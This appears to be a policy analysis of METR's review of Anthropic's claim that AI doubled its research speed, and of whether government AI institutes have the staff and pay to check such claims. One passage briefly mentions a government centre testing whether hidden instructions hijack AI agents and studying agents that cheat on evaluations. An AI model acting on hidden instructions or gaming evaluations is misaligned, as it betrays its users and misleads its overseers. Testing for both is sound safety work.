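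Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

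That interval overstates the estimate's certainty because it assumes one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable choices, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, making the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Choosing between these explanations takes someone who knows how companies prepare models for tests, and an outsider with the same spreadsheet could easily have settled on a different number.

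According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's rough rule for fixed compute, a real 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make the company's research nearly four times as fast, about twice METR's estimate. METR treated the self-reports as consistent with a doubling of research speed, but hard to interpret.

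METR then had to decide how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Next, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it reasoned that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but that none of them explained why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This argument works by elimination, so it depends on METR having considered every plausible alternative. Anthropic cut most of the supporting evidence from the public version.

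The 80% could matter for Anthropic's own twofold threshold. If the total speedup is exactly two and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone gives a factor of 1.8 if the contributions are added or 1.7 if they are multiplied, both below the threshold. But researchers were probably getting some help from AI during the baseline years too, so measuring against those years understates its total effect. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving its official position, read the assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

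According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speedup and was surprised by the result. This is some evidence that METR, which worries about AI risk, didn't go looking for acceleration. The team also changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as it got more detailed information, and said it wasn't confident in its final view. I find it easier to trust a team that reports this, though these changes of mind also suggest that a visit of two or three weeks would have produced a different answer.

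The second document that METR published on 5 November was its review of the August risk report, whose public version had put the speedup below two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, as Brinsa recounts, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to two. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

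| | February report, reviewed in May | August report, reviewed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Very low risk from automated research | Low risk, and a speedup below two |
| METR's evidence | The report, some non-public documents, METR's own tests | The private report, internal data, about 15 interviews |
| METR's verdict | Right conclusion, inadequate evidence | Risk was low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold |
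| Anthropic's control | Veto over publication | Redaction of anything non-public |

### What Anthropic cut

METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, which they did. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

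McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, since the evidence that would show an evaluator why a company has sped up would also help a rival do the same. METR had much less trouble earlier in the year, when it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a different kind of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Speedup claims may be harder to check in public than other claims about safety.

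Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might well welcome a claim that a company is improving twice as fast as before, which is another reason to want evidence for it.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. So the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question on which METR's own staff disagreed. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thought talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature because an auditor needs a standardised claim and a settled method, and the study of how humans might lose control of AI has neither. Other researchers have to see the evidence and argue over it before such methods can develop. Her argument was about risk in general,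 but it fits speedup claims well, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

A government could help by reading the 100-page assessment, without repeating the fieldwork. thezvi urges Congress to do this, by subpoena if necessary. An AI institute would need Anthropic's consent or legal authority to see the document. But reading it and questioning the people who wrote it might take a few specialists a few weeks. A confidential reading also wouldn't give rivals a plan to follow, provided the government kept the document secure.

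### Evaluators inside the company

While METR was working on the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also backed it. That same September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

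Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture exclusion could matter for speedup claims. If a model improved because of a better architecture, an evaluator who can't see the architecture will struggle to tell whether the idea came from a person or from Claude.

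Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions, but it must define them narrowly, and METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. As written, these terms are a large improvement on those from May. The November assessment doesn't show how they work in practice, because McCandlish said it was a separate project that began well before the embedded programme.

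Most other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the top of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio is starting, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

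Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, had found earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI on a project that METR published on 22 October. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar placement at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks with access to internal systems. These are useful precedents for outside access, but three weeks is short, given that METR took 11 weeks to reach an uncertain answer about speed.

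In all these cases, the company chooses its evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria including expertise in how evaluations of frontier models go wrong and independence, which rules out owning equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Those are good criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. No law requires Anthropic to give evaluators access, so it can presumably end that access. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, may request an external review of the August risk report, but hadn't done so when thezvi wrote about it.

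### Who pays METR

METR is funded by donations. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Given that sum, a lack of money probably wasn't the reason the Anthropic team had only two and a half people. METR more likely lacked qualified staff, or access for them.

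METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than one review. Anthropic supplied tokens for the November assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. The tokens are probably worth little next to $71 million, but they make METR dependent on developers in a way that a ban on cash payments doesn't cover.

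METR has closer ties to developers. It has advised them on their frontier safety policies, the type of document that contains thresholds like Anthropic's "factor of 2", and it now judges whether companies have crossed those thresholds. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Connections like these would be hard to avoid in a field where most people with the relevant experience got it at a handful of companies. They don't seem to have made METR lenient, since both of its reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research were critical.

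Outside reviewers' most important dependence on AI companies is probably for access. METR could find another donor, but only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's compute records. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to phrase things carefully this year, even if nobody asks it to. METR did criticise Anthropic in May and still got far more access in August. But that is one company on one occasion, and a company that reacted badly might never have let METR in again.

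### State audit laws and the same few people

New state audit laws, Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, could add to the demand for evaluators, and the companies that signed the White House accord will need them too. METR is already stretched by its work with several governments. It is partnering with AISI, gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and belongs to both California's cybersecurity task force and a consortium run by the US standards agency.

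Assessing speedup claims, at least, takes fairly few people. The Anthropic assessment took about half a person-year, so doing the same for five developers twice a year would take between five and six people working full time. A state could easily pay them but might struggle to hire them, because the work needs people who have recently done frontier research, and every body listed above would like to hire the same ones.

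Whether the state laws make this worse depends on what auditors have to check. If they check whether a developer followed its own written procedures, large professional firms can train people to do the work, and Accenture's arrival suggests that such firms want the business. METR might not compete for it, since METR refuses payment for risk assessments and companies in other industries usually pay for their own audits. If auditors have to judge whether a developer's risk estimates are right, they will need the same kind of people as METR. An audit of procedures would have passed a risk report that rounded 1.97 down to "not yet 2", but this kind of audit seems likelier to spread because it is cheaper and more people can do it.

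### Leaving the work to nonprofits

The best argument for relying on nonprofits is that one of them, METR, has gained access to a developer's internal data. When Anthropic released a model on 1 September without showing it to AISI, METR had been studying the company's data for nearly three weeks. Later that month, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to hold back. A developer may find it easier to open its records to a nonprofit that can't fine or regulate it. METR can also publish its internal disagreements, which a government department might find difficult.

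In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He is probably right about incidents and safety practices, where something important could sit in any of thousands of documents, but his objection is weaker for a speedup claim, which is a narrower question. Two and a half people made real progress on it, and although more would have helped, they would have faced the same redactions. A more relevant point comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, itself a possible evaluator, who says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*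 (2026) that access needs to come with expertise and with tests that others can repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis from what the company let it publish.

Security is a more practical worry. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. It also disclosed that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation that holds unreleased benchmark scores and training records will attract more skilled attackers than these. Government institutes will too, but they can usually call on a national security agency for help.

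The biggest weakness is that a nonprofit can review a company only if the company invites it. OpenAI has published two rounds of figures on research acceleration, and no outsider has published an assessment of them comparable to METR's work on Anthropic. If OpenAI prefers not to have one, METR can't force it to. A company could also invite reviewers while its numbers look reassuring and stop when they don't, and the public would learn only that there was no report that year.

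Governments also need someone other than METR for a second opinion on its findings. AISI and the EU AI Office already work with METR, and an institute that relies on METR to understand speedup claims will tend to agree with it about them. It would make more sense to let METR keep doing the fieldwork, require developers to show a government the unredacted results, and employ a few people there who can read them critically. Those people would need enough expertise, gained outside METR, to argue that 1.4 was a better estimate than 1.9.

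## Who works at the government institutes today

Checking a speedup claim takes about four people with the right backgrounds. All three institutes almost certainly employ more than four technical staff, but it is much harder to find out whether four of them have those backgrounds. The institutes publish headcounts more readily than their staff's work histories, and even the published headcounts conflict.

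### AISI

In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express said AISI had "roughly 100 employees". According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, AISI's own figure for August 2025 was around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. AISI is unlikely to have lost 150 people in nine months, especially since the government gave it £240 million in 2025. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, which would explain the difference. AISI's own figure is probably a better estimate of its total staff, though it is now more than a year old.

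The budget figures are also confusing. The newspaper described AISI as backed by £360 million. That must cover several years, since Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts the annual budget at about £66 million. At that rate, the 2025 money alone would last more than three and a half years. In October the government promised another £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), which would last nearly two more years. This funding helps recruitment, because a researcher who leaves a company for AISI can be fairly sure the job will still exist in two years.

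Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) that within three months of its founding, AISI had hired people with a combined total of over 50 years of technical experience at frontier developers. That could mean ten people with five years each, or 25 people with two. Its best-known recruits include Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who had worked at OpenAI. Others came from universities and British intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Someone who takes that route can be excellent at testing models without having seen how researchers at a frontier developer work day to day.

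The earliest recruits left industry about three years ago, so their knowledge of daily practice is badly out of date, but they should still be good at judging experiments. AISI would also want someone who left a developer within the past year, and it isn't publicly clear whether AISI has anyone like that.

The Strategic Awareness team at the AI Security Institute does the work most closely related to speedup claims. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the institute's job advertisement online in October 2025, describes a team that investigates where AI development is heading, tracks warning signals and briefs senior decision makers. The team sought people with broad knowledge of frontier research and deeper knowledge of a narrower subject, such as how companies train models, how performance grows with computing power, or how AI affects the labour market. Recruits might interview experts,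 run surveys, analyse test results or build quantitative models of AI progress.

METR used many of the same methods at Anthropic, so the team seems well suited to this work. However, the advertisement didn't mention AI's effect on AI research specifically. It also asked for data science skills such as statistical analysis and building dashboards, which differ from the skills needed to trace a company's figure back through its job logs.

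The advertised post required a security clearance, which could exclude the kind of researcher AISI needs. Candidates for clearance normally need at least two years' residence in the UK. A researcher who left a San Francisco laboratory last month would probably not qualify, though one who left Google DeepMind's London office probably would. AISI says it can take nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, so the rule may not apply to every post. But it does apply to the team most likely to examine speedup claims, which would presumably handle a developer's most sensitive records.

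AISI may have to look elsewhere in government for an economist. The October budget included £23 million for a separate AI Economics Institute, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. If Britain's labour economists go to work there and its machine learning researchers work at AISI, the two institutes would have to form a joint team, and any agreement with a developer would have to cover both.

AISI's parent department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. But its researchers receive no information about how developers train them, according to the May newspaper account. So AISI may well employ people who could interpret a company's compute records but have never had any to practice on.

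Staff turnover is harder to assess because AISI doesn't seem to publish a rate. Some people call working there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. AISI recently changed directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI official at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September.

### CAISSI

The American centre has far less money. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Mint and The Indian Express also give $10 million. The $55 million that people sometimes quote may have come from the EU AI Office, whose budget Transformer gives as €46.5 million and converts to $55 million. A budget figure may also cover all AI work at NIST, the centre's parent agency, whose Information Technology Laboratory runs AI programmes of its own.

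There doesn't seem to be an official headcount for the centre, but its $10 million budget allows a rough guess. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number would then be lower, unless NIST or another agency pays some of the salaries. AP calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures without saying how many.

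Its leadership has been unstable since the spring. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and Axios reported that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November there was still no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who became head of NIST on 30 June, was doing both jobs.

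Fall was an experienced manager of government science. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department's Office of Science and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, but none at an AI developer. A director doesn't need experience at an AI developer if the staff have it. Petropoulos and Reddel note that the US institute hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety within months of its founding.

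The centre's place in government is also changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Cairncross lost his job that same month and was replaced by Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer.

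Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both seem plausible. Pressure from the White House might get CAISI records that Anthropic wouldn't show to AISI. But an administration that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI has an interest in how the centre describes the speed of American AI research. Outsiders would struggle to detect any changes to the findings, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

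The best public description of CAISI's technical work is a set of slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026). According to the slides, CAISI ran automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, assessed models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, examined Chinese models, and measured how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. The list didn't include AI's effect on the pace of AI research. The agreements with frontier developers covered access to models before and after release, permission to attack their safeguards, and confidential sharing of test results, but not staffing data or compute records.

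The work described in the slides takes skill. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and used it to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent. It also studied how agents cheat on evaluations, and NIST published guidance on statistical models for evaluations. People who can do this could probably learn to check a company's usage data.

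The centre can also draw on more expertise than you would expect from its budget, because it chairs a taskforce that brings in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other agencies. The taskforce deals with national security risks, so its members are more likely to know about weapons than about research productivity.

One of NIST's jobs is close to checking speedup claims. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to launch projects that measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. By March, according to a NIST presentation, the agency was developing productivity measures with manufacturers and cybersecurity firms. The methods would largely work for an AI developer too, although NIST didn't list AI companies among its fields. At the end of the presentation, NIST asked its outside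 advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### The EU AI Office

The Commission first announced an AI Office of 140 people in May 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *New bureaucratic office will boost EU AI sector, EC claims* (2024). A year later the Office had about 100 and planned to reach 140 by the end of 2025, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. In autumn 2025 Transformer reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The Office fell short of that. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in a reply published around June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff.

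That reply also gave the most useful figure for speedup claims, the size of the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 people worked there, most of them with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". Press counts from the weeks around the start of enforcement on 2 August are slightly lower, at 36 in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report drawing on Politico. The gap makes little difference for a team of four, and could come from a few departures or from a different way of counting support staff or unfilled posts.

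The sources disagree more about the 2026 recruitment round. On 31 July AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" who would monitor AI companies. If they were all new, the group watching those companies would roughly double. But 38 is close to the size of the existing safety unit, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that a Commission official was still giving a total of around 145 staff at about the same time. AP may have described the existing unit as a new one, or the recruits may have been hired but not yet started. Until the Commission publishes a newer total, it would be unwise to count on 38 extra people.

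Critics think the unit is far too small in either case. Dagens PS reported that supervising the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units combined. In May 2026 he and four colleagues from other political groups told the Commission in a letter that its staffing plans didn't match the Office's tasks. Those tasks include addressing the risks of biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, so staff who checked speedup claims would have to drop other work.

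Some of the safety unit's early recruits had relevant experience. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Möller's job at Google may not have been in frontier research, though, and by autumn 2026 he had been away from the company for at least a year. Two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 "technology specialists" across the Office. The European Commission also lists economists among its staff, but doesn't say whether any of them know randomised trials or research productivity.

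The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Office, oversaw the unit in the meantime. Delescluse is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience. According to tportal, he had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding, and had no direct experience in AI safety. He does know how the Commission works, which matters because the Office has to send legally sound demands to large American companies.

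The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked inside its own institutions, as MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ anyone suitable. The Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but it still had no adviser a year later. It eventually chose Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, around the time enforcement began in August 2026, after the post had been open for about 20 months.

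Abate's field is verification and control, and he works on systems that behave partly at random, according to University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means showing, by mathematical proof where possible, that a system meets its specification. Someone with that training should be quick to notice when a company's conclusion goes beyond its evidence. But he would need colleagues to tell him whether a training run that stalled for a week was unusual, or how much time researchers spend debugging.

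Nationality rules limit whom the European Commission can hire. Transformer reported that Commission staff have to be EU citizens, while Kroet noted that the rules allow exceptions. The Commission has reason to be cautious about making exceptions. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president. Many Europeans with frontier AI experience have moved to the United States or prefer to live in London or Paris rather than Brussels. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

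The Office has a tool that the other two institutes lack. During an investigation, the Commission can interview a company's staff, which METR could do at Anthropic only by agreement. The interviewer has to know the staff's work to ask useful questions and recognise evasive answers.

### The skills each institute has and lacks

The table compares the four roles in a minimum team with what is publicly known about each institute. "Unclear" means a suitable person could well work there without anyone outside knowing.

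| Role | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher | Yes, several | Probably, among those who test agents | Probably a few, though cybersecurity is more common |
| Researcher who left a frontier developer within the past year | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Economist who knows randomised trials | Unclear; the AI Economics Institute might help | Unclear; NIST has related projects | Has economists, specialities unclear |
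| Data engineer who can trace company records | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

AISI has the strongest public evidence for the first role, since two of its researchers helped set up and review the test in which agents tried to write original machine learning papers. The "probably" entries for data engineers are inferences from the software that AISI and CAISI have built. A good engineer could move from building a test environment to auditing someone else's job logs in weeks, but turning a cybersecurity expert into a frontier researcher would take much longer.

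Cybersecurity skills are still useful for this work. Somebody has to keep a developer's records safe, and people who investigate breaches are used to reconstructing events from incomplete logs. But cybersecurity specialists are less likely to know whether an experiment was worth running, so an institute that employs many of them could easily audit the records thoroughly and then accept the company's judgement about the research.

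Four people would be under 5% of AISI's technical staff, but about a ninth of the 36 people in the EU safety unit. At CAISSI, they would be a tenth of the workforce even if the budget paid for 40 people. Reviewing five developers twice a year would take five or six people, about 15% of the EU unit. AISI could find that many without much disruption, but in Brussels someone would have to decide that research speed matters more than part of the work on biological or cyber risks.

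### Whether governments can attract and keep these people

AISI is the best evidence that a government can hire people with frontier experience. It did so within months and has since grown to around 250 staff. Ian Hogarth, its chair, credits this to a setup that spared it much of the usual civil service bureaucracy. AISI also started with £100 million and could recruit from more nationalities than the Commission. None of this depended on legal powers over AI companies.

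Britain may be a favourable case for recruitment, since London has one of the world's largest concentrations of AI researchers outside the United States, partly because Google DeepMind is there. But the United States has even more, so a shortage of people can't explain the state of CAISI. The centre's recent history is better evidence of how a government treats such an institute than of whether researchers will join one. The administration found a director in April and then dismissed him. A later administration, or this one if it changed its mind, could presumably recruit again.

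Even so, instability would seriously harm this kind of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Fall ran CAISI for only about three months. If he had started a similar assessment on his first day, he would have been leaving around the time it finished. METR also changed its conclusions several times as it learned more, so a team that lost its leader or half its members midway could easily stop at an earlier, less informed conclusion. Developers may also be reluctant to share their most sensitive records if they don't know who will run the institute next quarter or where the findings will go.

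The EU AI Office, by contrast, keeps its legal powers when an official resigns, and a Commission career can last decades, but it took about 18 months to fill one crucial post and 20 to fill another. If it keeps recruiting this slowly, it will struggle to hire anyone whose knowledge of frontier research is less than a year old, because some of that knowledge will be out of date before the contract is signed.

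The institutes also recruit from one another. Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to Brussels, and at least two people moved from the EU AI Office to AISI in 2025. Such moves spread experience of testing models, but they don't bring in anyone new from the developers. If all three institutes reported several hires with a background in frontier AI, some people might be counted more than once.

Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that the British and American institutes both once treated hiring from frontier companies as a key measure of their performance, which is how AISI came to have a figure of 50 years' combined experience. That figure would be more useful if AISI also reported when the experience ended. Governments could easily clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how many of an institute's staff have done research at a frontier developer within the past year, without naming them or their former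 employers. For judging speedup claims, having one such person might matter more than whether a safety unit has 36 or 40 people.

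## The pay gap with AI companies and ways to narrow it

A researcher who left a frontier developer within the past year is the hardest member of an audit team to find, and probably the most expensive. Civil service rules limit the salary governments can pay that person, and governments have no shares to offer. AI companies offer a higher salary, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary.

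### What the jobs pay

The table puts advertised government salaries next to outside estimates of total pay at AI companies. Sterling converts at $1.35 to the pound.

| Post | Salary a year | Total with equity |
|---|---|---|
| AISI researcher or engineer | £65,000–£145,000 ($88,000–$196,000) | No equity |
| CAISI technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | No equity |
| EU AI Office staff | $55,000–$120,000 (about $4,600–$10,000 a month), lightly taxed | No equity |
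| New PhD at an AI company | Part of the total | About $390,000 |
| Typical software engineer at an AI company | Part of the total | Over $500,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | Part of the total | $976,000 or more |

The British salary range comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which has a deadline of 30 September 2026. Most applicants are unlikely to be offered the top of that range. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June, had the same range, but AISI expected to hire at £85,000 to £95,000 and to offer the next level, £105,000 to £115,000, only to exceptional candidates.

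The American pay range is from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), posted in February. The job is a good comparison because it involves tracking indicators of AI progress and running machine learning experiments, which an evaluator of speedup claims would also need to do.

The EU range is older, since Transformer found it in advertisements in 2025. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists the grades for its next contract staff, Function Groups III and IV, but not their salaries. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so their salaries are worth more than they seem. Suppose an official keeps 85% of a $120,000 salary, or $102,000. A private employee who pays 40% of their salary in tax would have to earn $170,000 to take home as much.

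According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often get total pay of twice the cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers get five times the cap or more. The table applies those multiples to the 2025 cap of $195,200. Its figure for software engineers comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. They took it from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. These figures are American, and AI developers in London may well pay less.

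Some pay packages are too large for any government pay reform to match. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. That is $62.5 million a year, more than six times CAISSI's annual appropriation. But an audit team doesn't need the most sought-after researcher in the field, so the ordinary senior package is a better guide to what a government has to compete with.

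The British and American salary ceilings are almost identical, at $196,000 and $197,200. AISI is known for paying well, and it does by civil service standards, but it has built a much larger technical staff than the American centre without offering a higher top salary.

### Equity and a four-year comparison

An AI developer whose value is rising can pay staff in shares without spending cash. The shares also give staff a reason to stay, because they usually vest, meaning that employees gain ownership of them in stages over several years. A government department has no equivalent to offer, so even if it matched a company's salary, most of the pay gap could remain.

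The value of equity is hard to know in advance. Globes' *עד 90 אלף שקל בחודש*, a September 2026 article on AI researchers' pay in Israel, notes that what staff make from start-up options depends on whether the company succeeds, the terms of the options and whether they can sell the shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100, the option is worth $50 when the share rises to $150, but it isn't worth exercising if the share falls to $90. Shares keep some value after a fall, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. This is less of a problem for researchers at Google DeepMind because their parent company's shares are publicly traded.

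A senior researcher has a company package worth $976,000 a year, of which we assume $400,000 is salary and the rest is shares. Over four years, the salary comes to $1.6 million and the shares to about $2.3 million at their starting value. The totals below are for four years with no pay rises in any of the jobs.

| Job | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| AISI, at £145,000 a year | $783,000 |
| CAISSI, at $197,200 a year | $789,000 |
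| CAISSI, at the $250,600 limit on pay and bonuses | $1.0 million |
| Developer, shares become worthless | $1.6 million |
| Developer, shares lose half their value | $2.75 million |
| Developer, shares keep their value | $3.9 million |
| Developer, shares triple | $8.5 million |

On these assumptions, the company job pays more even if the shares become worthless, but this depends on how pay is split between salary and shares. If the salary were $250,000 and shares made up the rest, a researcher whose company collapsed would have earned about the same as a CAISSI official on maximum bonuses.

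The British figure leaves out the employer's pension contribution, which would add about £86,000 ($117,000) over the four years. The American job also comes with a pension and other benefits, so counting benefits for both jobs wouldn't change the comparison much.

The gap is wider for researchers with recent knowledge, whom an evaluator most wants, because they would have to give up unvested shares to take the job. Somebody who leaves the company after two years forfeits the unvested half of their shares, worth about $1.15 million at the starting price, and conflict-of-interest rules may also require them to sell the shares they keep. A researcher who left three years ago has already accepted the loss of unvested shares.

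### What a five-person team would cost

IFP estimates that an employee paid $195,200 costs CAISI about $350,000 a year including overhead, so five would cost $1.75 million. The other rows below add the same overhead, about $155,000 per person, to company pay. This assumes that the cost of an office and a payroll department doesn't rise with an employee's pay.

| Pay per person | Cost of five people | Share of $10 million | Share of $27 million |
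|---|---|---|---|
| $195,200, the 2025 cap | $1.75 million | 18% | 6% |
| $390,000, a new PhD's package | $2.7 million | 27% | 10% |
| $976,000, a senior researcher's package | $5.7 million | 57% | 21% |

Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026, and a loan brought the centre's funding to about $15 million. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

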